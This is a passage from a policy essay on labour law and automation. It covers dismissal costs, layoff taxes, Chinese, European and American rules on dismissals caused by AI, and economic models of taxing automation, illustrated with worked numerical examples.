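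By contrast, uncertainty makes firms wait longer to dismiss workers. Suppose a program has a nine-in-ten chance of working and saving 600 a month, and a three-month trial would show whether it works. The saving counts only until the worker would have left anyway, which makes it worth 40,000 today (600 ÷ 0.015). If the program fails and the firm has already dismissed her, it must spend 8,000 to replace her.

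- With no dismissal cost, dismissing her at once is worth 0.9 × 40,000 − 0.1 × 8,000 = 35,200. Running the trial first is worth about 34,400, so the firm skips it.
- With a dismissal cost of 24,000, dismissing her at once is worth 11,200. Running the trial first is worth about 13,800, because the firm pays the 24,000 only if the program works.

A dismissal cost can prevent mistakes like the one Commonwealth Bank of Australia made with its voice bot. This benefit shrinks as firms learn what the software can do.

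### What the next recruit pays

The same F counts against every applicant. Suppose a firm expects to automate a job in T months and to dismiss whoever is then doing it. Allowing for interest and for the chance that she leaves first, the dismissal cost is worth F × e^(−(r+q)T) to the firm on the day it hires her. The equivalent monthly charge, for as long as she is employed, is

(r + q) × F ÷ (e^((r+q)T) − 1)

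With the same numbers, this adds about 71 a month to the cost of a recruit if automation is ten years off, 503 if it is three years off and 1,825 if it is one year off. The last figure is larger than any hiring credit in the American and British proposals of 2025 and 2026. When automation is distant, a dismissal cost discourages dismissals much more than it discourages hiring, as Bentolila and Bertola found. As automation gets closer, the difference nearly disappears.

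The formula assumes that the firm knows when automation will arrive. If the firm knows only that automation has an equal chance of arriving in any month, the charge is F divided by the expected number of months until it arrives. If the expected wait is ten years, the charge is 200 a month instead of 71, because the software might arrive before the recruit has had time to leave. If it is one year, the charge is 2,000 a month. A dismissal cost can therefore deter hiring even when the firm isn't sure that the job will be automated.

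In practice, dismissing recruits costs less than this, because most of them have little service when the software arrives. At the OECD average, dismissing someone after nine months would cost about 4,400, which adds about 335 a month to the cost of employing a recruit if automation is a year away. Severance that grows with service therefore harms entrants less than a flat charge, though it also causes less delay. Young people may also get the jobs but at lower pay, if employers pass part of the cost on to them.

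### A tax that covers what the public loses

Blanchard and Tirole (2006), in *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection*, derive a layoff tax equal to the unemployment benefits paid to the dismissed worker. In their model, workers dislike risk, firms do not, and each job's productivity varies at random, so it makes sense to insure the workers. But if the insurance fund pays the benefits and the firm pays nothing, the firm will dismiss people whose jobs are still worth keeping once those benefits are counted. The tax corrects this and also pays for the benefits.

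Cahuc and Zylberberg, in *Optimum Income Taxation and Layoff Taxes*, also count the payroll taxes that the state loses while the worker has no job. At the earlier figures of 1,600 a month in benefits and 1,000 in lost taxes and contributions, the tax for someone who takes six months to find work would be 9,600 if it covers benefits alone and 15,600 if it also covers the lost taxes and contributions. If many sectors shed jobs at once and the search takes a year, both amounts double.

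A tax of 15,600 changes a firm's decision only when dismissal would gain it less than that. Suppose software would save 100 a month on a job, which is worth about 6,700 to the firm. Without a tax, the firm would dismiss the worker, which would cost the public more than twice that amount. With the tax, it keeps her. In case B the saving is worth 200,000, so the firm pays the tax and dismisses her, and the state can use the money for her benefits. A layoff tax set on this principle would therefore save few jobs from cheap and capable software, but it would make firms, rather than the public, pay for the dismissals they gain from.

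Cahuc and Zylberberg calculate that introducing a layoff tax could significantly raise employment and output, which seems to contradict Hopenhayn and Rogerson. Hopenhayn and Rogerson add a tax to an economy where firms already bear the full cost of their dismissals, so it can only do damage. In Cahuc and Zylberberg's economy, the state pays benefits and loses revenue when firms dismiss workers, and a tax can make firms take that loss into account. The case for a layoff tax weakens if firms already pay as much in severance or court costs as the public loses. Blanchard and Tirole have urged France to introduce a layoff tax, cut payroll taxes by the same amount and give judges a smaller role in dismissals.

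Blanchard and Tirole also examine conditions under which their simple rule needs changing. One is that a firm may be unable to pay. A layoff tax would hit a firm short of cash in case A when it could least afford it, whereas a firm that automates can pay the tax out of what it saves. Another is that firms and workers differ, so a tax on each dismissal falls most heavily on employers who hire people whose prospects are uncertain.

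The United States already has something close to a layoff tax, since firms that have laid off more workers pay a higher rate of unemployment insurance tax. *Unemployment Insurance Experience Rating and Labor Market Dynamics* (Ratner, 2012) presents a model in which this reduces both job creation and job destruction, and its comparison of states and industries with different tax schedules supports that result. Since 2022, in the sectors that rely most on short contracts, France has charged higher contributions to firms whose separation rate is above the average for their sector. That design would fail in a wave of automation, because if every insurer dismissed a fifth of its clerks in the same year, the average would rise too and no insurer would pay more.

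Employers can also avoid a layoff tax that covers only dismissals by ending the job through mutual agreement. In France, the Netherlands and some other countries, a worker who leaves this way can still claim unemployment benefits, so the firm can give the worker part of the tax it saves while the state pays the benefits. Applying the tax to any departure that leads to a benefit claim would close this gap. Firms could still avoid the tax by not replacing workers who quit or retire, and the tax gives them more reason to do so.

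### Permanent and temporary contracts

Fixed-term contracts are an easier way to avoid the cost of dismissal. An employer who expects software to take over a job in a year can hire someone for a year and let the contract lapse. If a permanent recruit would bring a charge of 1,825 a month, the employer seems to have little reason to hire one. Italy's layoff tax creates this incentive, because employers owe it for dismissing permanent staff but not fixed-term ones.

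In about a quarter of OECD countries, a firm can end a fixed-term job at any time at virtually no cost, usually because it can use any number of short contracts in a row. Elsewhere the law normally allows two to four. Among countries that cap the total length, the average cap is 41 months, which gives employers time to wait for much new software to become available.

Restricting temporary contracts can move people into permanent ones. In 2022 Spain abolished its most widely used type of temporary contract and required firms to show a temporary need. The share of employees on permanent contracts rose from about 74 per cent at the end of 2021 to 84 per cent in early 2024. Permanent contracts with intermittent work, which guarantee no minimum hours, account for less than a fifth of the rise, although critics expected firms to switch to them. Georgieff reports that similar restrictions in Italy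 and Portugal also reduced temporary work, with limited effects on total employment.

Employers' use of temporary contracts depends on more than the legal gap between these and permanent contracts. Latvia has fairly strict rules on dismissing permanent staff and almost none on ending fixed-term contracts, yet only 2.4 per cent of its employees were on fixed-term contracts in 2024, against an OECD average of 11 per cent. Employers in Spain, Italy and Portugal use far more temporary staff than those in Latvia, partly because temporary workers with few alternatives seldom go to court.

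The Spanish reform affected jobs that employers had filled with one temporary worker after another, so most of the work was lasting. If an employer expects the work to disappear in a year, a ban on temporary contracts means it must either make a costly permanent hire or hire nobody. The worker might be better off with the one-year contract, particularly if she is young and the job teaches her something. A government that restricts temporary contracts during fast automation should therefore expect some vacancies to disappear, and monitor hiring of young people as well as the share of permanent jobs.

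### What happened when countries changed the rules

American state courts began to limit employers' freedom to dismiss workers at different times, which allows comparisons between states. Under one of these limits, an employer's assurances about job security can count as a contract. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, by Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), found that this limit reduced state employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. The effect was initially largest for young, female and less skilled workers. The paper found no clear effect from two other limits.

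*Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), a companion study of American factories and firms by Autor, Kerr and Kugler, found that such rulings were followed by less movement of workers, fewer new firms, more capital per worker and lower productivity. It also found strong employment growth, contrary to what the first study would suggest, but described its results as tentative. The American evidence therefore supports the prediction of less movement better than any prediction about the number of jobs.

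Italian evidence also suggests that dismissal costs reduce worker movement. In 1990 Italy began requiring firms with up to 15 employees to pay compensation of 2.5 to 6 months' wages for unfair dismissal, while the rules for larger firms stayed the same. *Effects of Employment Protection and Product Market Regulations* (Kugler and Pica, 2003) compared the two groups and found that both hiring and departures fell at small firms relative to large ones.

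Matjaž Koman and three co-authors studied 164,048 yearly observations of firms in OECD countries. According to University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), stricter dismissal rules make a firm's employment respond less to changes in its output and also lower its employment overall. Firms compensate by investing more in other assets, especially where production needs a lot of labour. A government that raises dismissal costs to protect jobs from machines may therefore encourage automation. However, the comparison relies on changes in national law, and governments tend to change dismissal law when economic conditions are already unusual.

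Italy has also tested the opposite policy. Its 2012 reform cut dismissal costs, which should help people who lose their jobs find new ones if those costs discourage hiring. Francesconi and Sonedda compared people whose jobs ended in the year after the reform with people whose jobs ended in the year to June 2011. Twelve months after losing their jobs, the first group were 7 percentage points less likely to be back in work, and those who found work earned 15 per cent less when rehired. Nearly three years on, the gaps had narrowed to 1 percentage point and 4 per cent. Young people and workers in the South, whom the reform was partly meant to help, did worst. The published version, Francesconi and Sonedda (2026), reaches the same conclusions.

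Their explanation is that cheaper dismissal changed what employers infer about applicants. When dismissal was difficult, firms mostly paid weak workers to resign, so an applicant without a job might have quit. Once dismissal became cheap, more of the people looking for work were ones an employer had chosen to let go, and firms lowered their offers to everyone. This effect would probably be weaker when a firm dismisses an entire claims department because of software, since other employers have little reason to think less of the individual clerks.

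The recession is another possible explanation. People who lost their jobs after the reform were looking for work in 2012 and 2013, when the Italian labour market was considerably worse than it had been for those whose jobs ended in the year to June 2011. Francesconi and Sonedda kept the two groups close in time and tried several other methods to limit this problem, but no comparison across those years can eliminate it. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the claim that weaker protection quickly helps outsiders. Pigini and Staffolani (2021), in *Firing Costs and Job Loss*, also report a surprising result from Italy's next reform, the Jobs Act of 2015. Permanent recruits on the new contract, which had lower dismissal costs, were no less likely to have kept their jobs three and a half years later than those on the old one.

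### The trade unions' reply

The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, set out the case for strong protection in *Employment Protection Works* (May 2026). The paper argues that strict rules reduce hiring and dismissals by about the same amount, so they steady employment without lowering it. It attributes the divide between secure and insecure jobs to the gap in protection between permanent and temporary contracts, and proposes closing that gap by protecting temporary workers better. It also rejects the claim that dismissal law explains Europe's low investment in AI.

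Much of this agrees with the research. Cross-country studies have not found a consistent link between strict rules and unemployment, and the Spanish reform shows that a country can narrow the gap without weakening permanent contracts. TUAC's strongest evidence concerns who gains from weaker protection. It cites an OECD study of the Jobs Act in which productivity at affected firms grew by an average of 1 per cent a year more over five years, while workers' share of income fell by up to 0.7 per cent. Protection gives workers bargaining power and makes them more willing to report unsafe conditions.

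The claim that hiring and dismissal effects cancel out is less secure when automation is fast. It is based on recessions, when a firm that avoids dismissing a worker does not have to replace them later. In case B, the worker keeps the job for a few more months at most, while the recruit the firm decided not to hire misses out on a job that might have lasted a year or more. The totals could still balance, but incumbents would gain at the expense of entrants.

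Only the bargaining argument still holds. Severance of 24,000 does not delay the worker's dismissal in case B by even a month, but it gives her eight months of the firm's savings. A government could avoid discouraging new hires by limiting the higher severance to people already employed on the day it announces the change, provided that employers believe it will not do the same again. But these workers would lose the entitlement if they moved to another employer, so some would wait to be dismissed when they ought to be looking for work.

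## Writing a dismissal rule for jobs replaced by AI

Raising the cost of every dismissal discourages hiring across the economy, so a government may prefer a rule that applies only when AI has taken over the work. It must then decide which dismissals count, who must prove the cause, what the employer must offer before dismissing someone, and what the worker receives if the employer breaks the rule. Chinese courts have been the strictest so far. Most European countries accept automation as a reason for redundancy but attach conditions, and the American states that have acted mainly ask employers to disclose when automation is the reason.

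### China: the employer chose to automate

Chinese employers need a legal ground to dismiss someone. When replacing workers with AI, they have relied on Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law (translated in China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China*, 2012). The article lets an employer dismiss a worker if the circumstances behind the contract have changed so much that it cannot be performed, and the parties cannot agree on new terms. The employer must give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay.

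Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him. The arbitration panel held that a change of circumstances must be something the employer could not foresee or resist, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to move (Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025)). The company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it was passing an ordinary business risk on to Liu. The company went to court and lost twice, according to The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026).

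In the best-known case, from Hangzhou, Zhou checked the output of language models for 25,000 yuan a month until the models took over his job. The company offered him a junior post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. Zhou wanted more, and he won at arbitration, in a district court and on appeal. *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (EHangzhou, 2026) reports that the appeal court found AI was not the kind of major change the law means, which is typically a merger or relocation. The court also found that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform, and that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable offer. It ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan, over ten months of Zhou's old salary (Wang, 2026, *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*).

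A Guangzhou court reached the same result for a graphic designer called Wei. His employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court awarded him another 35,000. The judge said companies should offer other positions or training before they end a contract, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

The Hangzhou court published its ruling as a "typical case". Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases* explains that Chinese judges use these to convey policy on new problems more quickly than formal interpretations allow. Other courts will probably follow the ruling, but it does not change the statute, which gives employers another route. Article 41 lets a firm cut 20 or more people, or a tenth of its staff, after a "major technological updating" if it still has too many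 people after trying to change their contracts. The firm must explain the plan to the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report to the labour department. An insurer that follows this procedure may therefore be able to replace 50 clerks with software legally, even though replacing just one may break the law. CBL Translations reports that half of Chinese disputes over mass layoffs involve a claim of major operational difficulties, and that employers rarely cite technological change.

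The courts' distinction between a choice and an outside event is also less clear than it looks. If every other insurer settles claims at a quarter of the cost, the last one still using clerks will lose its customers, and can then dismiss the clerks under Article 41 because it is in serious difficulty. A firm that automates early, when it can easily afford to look after its staff, faces a stricter rule than one that waits until it is in trouble. This makes sense if the aim is to charge firms that profit from automation, as a layoff tax would, but less sense if it is to keep people in work, because the clerks lose their jobs in both cases.

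### Europe: a valid reason, and a search for other work

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, set out the usual European approach in its Convention 158 of 1982. An employer needs a valid reason to dismiss a worker, based on the worker's conduct or ability or the needs of the business. Before dismissing workers for economic, technological or similar reasons, the employer must consult their representatives about how to avoid the dismissals or reduce the harm to workers. France and Spain have ratified the convention. Germany has not, but its law has much the same structure.

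Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* points out that French law lists technological change among the grounds for economic dismissal. The employer must first try to adapt the worker's skills and look for another job for her. German courts check whether the work has really gone, whether the firm has a vacancy that the worker could fill after reasonable retraining, and whether it chose fairly among colleagues in similar jobs. They do not judge whether automating was wise unless the decision was plainly arbitrary. Under either system, the employer in case B could lawfully dismiss the worker if it had no other suitable work for her.

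In 2019, a Spanish labour court in Las Palmas de Gran Canaria came close to the Chinese position. It ruled that a company had unfairly dismissed an office worker after a software robot took over her tasks, because the wish to cut labour costs and become more competitive did not justify the dismissal by itself. Other courts need not follow this first-instance ruling, and Spanish law still accepts technical change as a ground for dismissal. Fierro Rodríguez (2026) calls the Hangzhou ruling "not exportable" in a Spanish comment on the case, *Una sentencia china no exportable sobre despido e inteligencia artificial*.

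Even when a Spanish worker wins in court, the employer can usually choose to pay compensation instead of taking her back. For recent service this is 33 days' pay per year worked, compared with 20 days for a justified dismissal. After four years, losing therefore costs the employer an extra 52 days' pay. The savings from the software in case B would cover that in under three months.

Spanish law is more demanding when an employer keeps the job but says the worker cannot adapt to new technology. The employer must offer her a paid course and then wait at least two months before dismissing her. A rule on AI could include the same requirements for jobs that software changes but does not eliminate, such as that of a junior accountant who now checks drafts instead of writing them.

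### The United States: telling people why

In every American state except Montana, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason a statute does not forbid, and replacement by AI is not a forbidden reason. State legislators have instead built on WARN, the existing law on mass layoffs, which requires larger employers to give written notice, usually 60 days ahead. These measures were in place or before Congress in early December 2026.

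| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | Employers disclose whether a layoff is related to AI | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employers disclose whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | Signed in June 2026, in force since October |
| California's SB 951 | Employers describe the automated work in the layoff notice | Signed 30 September 2026, not yet in force |
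| California's SB 947 | Employers may not rely solely on AI to dismiss or discipline someone | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor | Bills in both houses, not passed |

Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives July 2027 as the start date for SB 951, but the act sets no date. California laws without one normally take effect on 1 January of the following year.

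SB 947, California's No Robo Bosses Act, regulates managers' use of software to decide whom to fire, but does not ban replacing people with AI. If an automated system was the main evaluator, a person has to review and corroborate the decision, and the worker can ask for the data behind it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). A manager who personally decides to replace 40 clerks with software complies with the act. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that Californians can still lose a job to AI as long as a human makes the decision. The European Union's AI Act similarly regulates how employers use AI in decisions about staff and does not forbid redundancies caused by it.

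### Proving that AI was the cause

Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 clerks in a year, 60 because software took over their work and 40 because sales fell. If the law covers only layoffs that AI caused "in whole", this layoff is exempt, and any employer could avoid the law by adding a few unrelated cuts. If the law covers layoffs that AI caused "primarily", this layoff is covered. If the numbers were reversed, it would not be, but a law that said "in substantial part" would probably still apply.

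California's legislators tried all three wordings before passing SB 951. The table draws on the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an account by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an attorney's analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026) and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

| | Early version | June 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the layoff | In whole or primarily | In whole | In whole or in substantial part |
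| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25 per cent of staff | 50 workers in 30 days | 50 workers in 30 days, at sites with 75 or more staff |
| Notice | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Right to bid first for the employer's other posts | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| When the employer stops hiring for an occupation | Notify the state | Notify the state | No notice, but the state must report on the subject by 1 January 2028 |

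The final test of cause is the broadest, probably because much less depends on it. California employers already owed 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the reason. The new act also requires them to state which jobs AI is replacing, which tasks it will do and what type of system it is. This is roughly the information Challenger and Lightcast asked for, and it would help a government tell case A from case B. The act gives workers no extra time and no claim to another job.

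A disclosure rule also depends on employers' honesty. Giella reports that no layoff notice in New York has cited AI in the year since the state began asking about it, although employers across the country often cite AI when they announce job cuts. Perhaps few of those cuts were in New York or large enough to require a notice. But an employer that leaves the AI box blank runs little risk, because outsiders cannot easily prove the answer wrong.

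The Chinese rulings have a similar weakness. In the published cases the employers themselves gave new technology as the reason for the dismissals, so nobody had to prove it. An employer that has read the rulings will give a different reason, such as falling sales or poor performance. The worker in case B would then need records of what the software does, which only the firm has.

A better rule would depend on what happened to the work. A dismissal would count as replacement by AI if the work continues and software now does it, or if software lets fewer people do it. A layoff made only to free up money for a data centre would not count. The employer should carry the burden of proof, as it already does in German redundancy cases. For example, the law could presume that AI was the cause if the firm introduced software for the worker's tasks within a year of her dismissal, and let the firm rebut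 this with records of output and hours. The presumption would also apply to some firms that cut jobs for other reasons. A firm that lost a third of its orders in the year it bought a chatbot would have to show that the lost orders explain the cuts. This is hard for a small firm with poor records, so the presumption might apply only to firms above a certain size.

Wang reports that Ma Yide, a member of China's National People's Congress, has proposed that companies file an employment impact assessment before large-scale AI deployment replaces workers. The assessment would give a court a dated record of what the firm expected, though firms would soon learn to word their assessments cautiously.

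### The Chinese rule in case B

Suppose the worker in case B has been in her job for four years. Chinese law gives her a month's pay per year of service, or 16,000, if the dismissal is lawful, and twice that, 32,000, if it is not. The software saves the firm 3,000 a month, so the firm recovers even the larger sum in less than eleven months and dismisses her anyway. By the formula in the previous section, it would keep her only if the dismissal cost more than 200,000. At two months' pay per year of service, she would need 25 years in the job, or somewhat more because the compensation grows while the firm waits.

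Chinese law also lets a worker who wins her case demand her job back. This could cost the firm much more, because it would lose 3,000 a month until she left, a loss worth about 200,000 at the start. The firm would rather pay her a large sum to resign, and she might accept far less than 200,000 because she would have little to do in the job. The right to reinstatement would therefore mostly increase what the firm pays her to leave. But a court can award money instead if the contract can no longer be performed, and an employer that has closed the whole department will argue that it can't.

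The duty to offer another post does more, provided the firm has useful work for her. If she keeps her pay of 4,000 a month in a post where her work is worth 3,600, the firm loses 400 a month. Until she leaves, that adds up to about 27,000 in today's money (400 ÷ 0.015), which is less than the 32,000 in compensation it would owe for dismissing her, so it transfers her. The firm breaks even if her work is worth 3,520 a month, or 3,760 if it owes only the ordinary 16,000. Doubling the compensation therefore changes the outcome only for workers whose work in the new post would be worth between 3,520 and 3,760 a month.

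A modest pay cut would widen that range more. If the law accepted a transfer offer at 90 per cent of her old pay, and treated dismissal as lawful if she refused, the firm would lose money on the transfer only if her new work was worth less than 3,600. It would still prefer the transfer to paying 32,000 as long as her new work was worth more than about 3,120. The Hangzhou court ruled out a cut of 40 per cent but did not say what cut would be reasonable. A legislator could set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent, so that both sides know it before they go to court. Entrants lose out, because the firm would often have advertised the post it gives to a transferred worker.

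Workers also have to enforce the rule themselves. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state has neither the capacity to enforce its own labour laws rigorously nor much interest in doing so. Zhou had been through arbitration before his company took him to court in August 2025, and the final ruling came in April 2026. Few dismissed workers can wait that long, particularly when 35,000 yuan is at stake.

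### Ways round the rule

The easiest way to avoid this rule, as with any dismissal rule, is to leave posts unfilled. Early versions of SB 951 tried to address this by requiring notice whenever an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, even if no one already in that occupation lost their job. Employers could have said the stop was temporary. Payroll records would be more reliable, since a tax authority can see from them that a firm has hired no junior accountants for 18 months without asking why.

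A firm can also outsource the work. An insurer that closes its claims department and pays a contractor that uses AI can say that it bought a cheaper service and replaced nobody with software. In the EU, workers sometimes move to the new contractor with their contracts intact. But in services that depend mainly on labour, this usually happens only if the contractor takes on a large part of the old staff, and a contractor with good software doesn't need to. A rule based on whether software now does the work could cover outsourcing too, if it applies wherever the work is done and requires the firm to find out from its contractor.

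Employers can also push people to resign. A less determined worker than Zhou might have resigned when offered 60 per cent of his pay. Chinese law requires workers' written agreement to any change in their contracts and entitles them to severance if they leave because their employer has underpaid them. Legislators elsewhere could go further and treat a resignation as a dismissal if it comes soon after a pay cut above the permitted limit.

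Performance targets are harder to police. An employer could raise a claims clerk's target to match the software's output, then dismiss her for missing it. Chinese law requires the employer to train or transfer her first, but a short course would not help her match the software. The court would have to compare her target with the one for the same job before the employer adopted the software.

Finally, the firm can offer money for a voluntary departure. If the worker in case B knows that she would probably win 32,000 in court, she can refuse anything much lower, and settling for about that amount saves both sides from going to court. If she doesn't know, she may sign for 10,000. A government could require firms to state in writing, with every such offer, what the worker would be legally entitled to if she refused, and to give her two or three weeks to get advice before signing.

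## Deciding whether to slow automation

A rule that makes employers wait before dismissing people also makes them adopt software later. A subsidy for keeping workers has a similar effect, and a credit for hiring a junior accountant narrows the difference in cost between hiring her and using software. A government that uses these instruments therefore slows automation to some extent, whether it means to or not.

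Slowing automation usually wastes resources, because a firm automates when software does the same work with fewer of them. The argument for slowing it needs four premises. First, workers must take a long time to move to other jobs. Second, firms must ignore some of the harm they cause, or the government must care who bears it. Third, the government must have no cheaper remedy, such as paying the workers directly. Fourth, workers must gain something from the delay beyond a later dismissal date. Economists have mostly worked on the second premise, and their models differ in which harm firms ignore.

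### Workers who cannot borrow

In Beraja and Zorzi's model (*Inefficient Automation*, 2024), the harm comes from workers running short of money before their incomes recover. A worker whose occupation is automated earns less for some years, then partly recovers as she finds and learns another job. She would like to borrow against her later income, but few banks lend to people between jobs, so an extra 1,000 this year is worth much more to her than 1,000 in ten years. Her employer compares this year's costs with later profits at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how short of money she is. A tax on automation makes firms invest less in the early years, so wages in her occupation fall more slowly while she most needs the money.

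Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger version of the model to American wages since 1980. In this version, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years without a tax and within 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It benefits workers in automated occupations as much as a 0.80 per cent rise in their consumption would. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19 per cent, later generations lose 0.08 per cent and the overall gain is 0.20 per cent. Giving workers in automated occupations the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

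### A tax that fades

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy without assuming that firms make mistakes. In their model, the government taxes automation because the workers affected need income most in the first years. They estimate that only 2.7 per cent of American workers in routine jobs moved to other kinds of work each year, so about three-quarters were still there after ten years. Automation reduced income in these jobs by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000. The best tax would have been 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 per cent by 2020 in the version that is phased out soonest.

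Taxing automation can reduce output less than slowing technical progress does. Suppose the state charges 100 a month for each job that software takes over. A firm that saves 3,000 a month pays the tax and automates anyway. Only firms that would have saved less than 100 hold back, so the economy loses very little output, and the state collects revenue. If the software arrived later, the economy would lose the whole 3,000 a month until then. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technical progress, even when the government doesn't tax automation.

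They also give two reasons to limit the tax. First, it keeps pay higher in the old occupation, which gives workers less reason to leave, so it should be phased out faster if workers respond strongly to pay. Second, it would be unnecessary if the state could identify the people who lost out and pay them directly, though this is hard in practice. The American programme for people who lose work to imports pays out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income lost to trade.

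Other models also support a temporary tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, would tax robots only while the current generations of routine workers are still working. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero in its baseline case. This is consistent with a temporary tax, because the paper compares economies that have finished adjusting, and by then the tax has ended in the other models too. For AI, the timing may depend on which jobs people can move to. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax becomes optimal when office and professional workers start to consider manual jobs.

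### Customers who lose their pay

A dismissed worker spends less, and her old employer bears only a small part of the lost sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) builds its model on this. Suppose a firm saves 2,800 a month by replacing a worker paid 4,000 with software that costs 1,200. If she recovers 30 per cent of her lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 1,400 a month in sales. If it has ten equal firms, her old employer loses 140 and its competitors lose the other 1,260.

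Each firm therefore weighs a saving of 2,800 against its own loss of 140, although the firms' combined loss is 1,400. In the model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms eventually stop, but too late. With these values and a large number of firms, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profit. They can't solve the problem by agreeing to hold back, because each earns more by breaking the agreement. Competition makes the problem worse, while a monopolist would automate the amount that maximises profit because it would bear the whole loss.

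Severance raises the cost of automating and gives the worker money to spend, but it would close the gap only if it replaced all of the worker's lost income. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm also narrow the gap. A universal basic income or a tax on profits leaves it unchanged, because neither affects the gain from automating one more job. Apart from full severance, only a tax on each automated job closes the gap. In this example the tax is about 1,400 a month, which is more than the software costs and far more than the taxes of 5 to 10 per cent in the other two models.

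The argument that layoffs reduce sales is the weakest basis for a policy to slow automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has one industry, and in its basic version owners spend none of their profits there. Real owners might spend the money elsewhere, and a central bank could cut interest rates if total spending fell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs also reduce sales in other industries, so a model of a single industry understates the harm. Their model makes the testable prediction that profits should fall while firms replace large numbers of workers, but they accept that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to show this.

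### Using dismissal costs or subsidies instead of a tax

No major economy levies a general tax on automation, but most have dismissal costs, and the delays the two cause can be compared. Suppose software for a 4,000-a-month job starts out costing 4,000 a month and gets steadily cheaper. With a 10 per cent tax on the software, the firm automates when the price falls to 3,636, because the tax then brings the total to 4,000. By then the saving before tax has reached 364 a month. Under the earlier formula for the delay caused by a dismissal cost, a cost of about 24,000, or six months' pay, makes the firm wait for the same saving.

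| Tax | Saving at which the firm automates | Dismissal cost with the same effect | Delay if the saving grows by 5 a month | Delay if it grows by 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent (highest rate in Beraja and Zorzi) | 262 a month | 4.4 months' pay | 4.4 years | 2.6 months |
| 10 per cent (highest rate in Lehr and Restrepo) | 364 a month | 6.1 months' pay | 6.1 years | 3.6 months |
| 1,400 a month (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas) | 1,400 a month | 23 months' pay | 23 years | 14 months |

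For staff with twenty years' service, average notice and severance in the OECD already discourage a firm from automating about as much as the taxes in the first two rows. The last two columns matter more for AI. A 10 per cent tax delays automation by six years when technology improves slowly, as it did in the decades to which these models were fitted, but by less than four months when it improves twenty times as fast. In case B, where software already saves 3,000 a month, none of the three taxes would make the firm wait.

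Dismissal costs are also a poor substitute for a tax on software because they do not apply when a firm automates a post that someone has just left. The tax does apply, so it helps the graduate who might have filled the post, whereas a dismissal cost makes her more expensive to hire. The tax in the first two models also fades on a known schedule, while dismissal law usually stays in force until a government is willing to face a political fight to change it.

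A retention subsidy of 364 a month would have the same effect on the firm's decision as the 10 per cent tax. However, the state would have to pay it for everyone in the occupation, including people whose jobs were safe for years. For 10,000 claims clerks that is about 44 million a year, while the tax would cost the state nothing and raise money once firms automated. Short-time work can't have this effect, since it pays only for hours that people don't work.

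### What a slowdown costs, and who pays

The main drawback of slowing automation is lost output. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that European firms using AI produce more per worker and pay their staff more, with no sign of short-run job losses. Medium and large firms get most of the gains. Dismissal costs are also most likely to hold back these firms, because they have more existing staff to reorganise than small firms and start-ups.

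Workers outside the automated occupations bear part of the cost of slowing automation. When software makes claims handling cheaper, insurance gets cheaper, and people who work elsewhere can buy more with their pay. Slowing automation delays that gain, which is why these workers lose in Beraja and Zorzi's results.

Work can also move abroad. If one country taxes software, an insurer can send its claims to a contractor in a country that does not, and the first country loses both the jobs and the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that governments act together or charge for imports made with untaxed automation, as some do for carbon. Dismissal costs are harder to avoid by moving work abroad, because the insurer owes severance whether software or a foreign contractor replaces the clerk, but a new company can avoid them by setting up elsewhere.

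Finally, the tax system may be causing the excessive automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital, and that this has pushed automation beyond the desirable level. They estimate that optimal taxes on the two would raise employment by 4 per cent. Where taxes are the cause, a government can cut taxes on wages instead of penalising dismissals, which avoids making jobs harder to get.

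### Whether dismissal law slows technology

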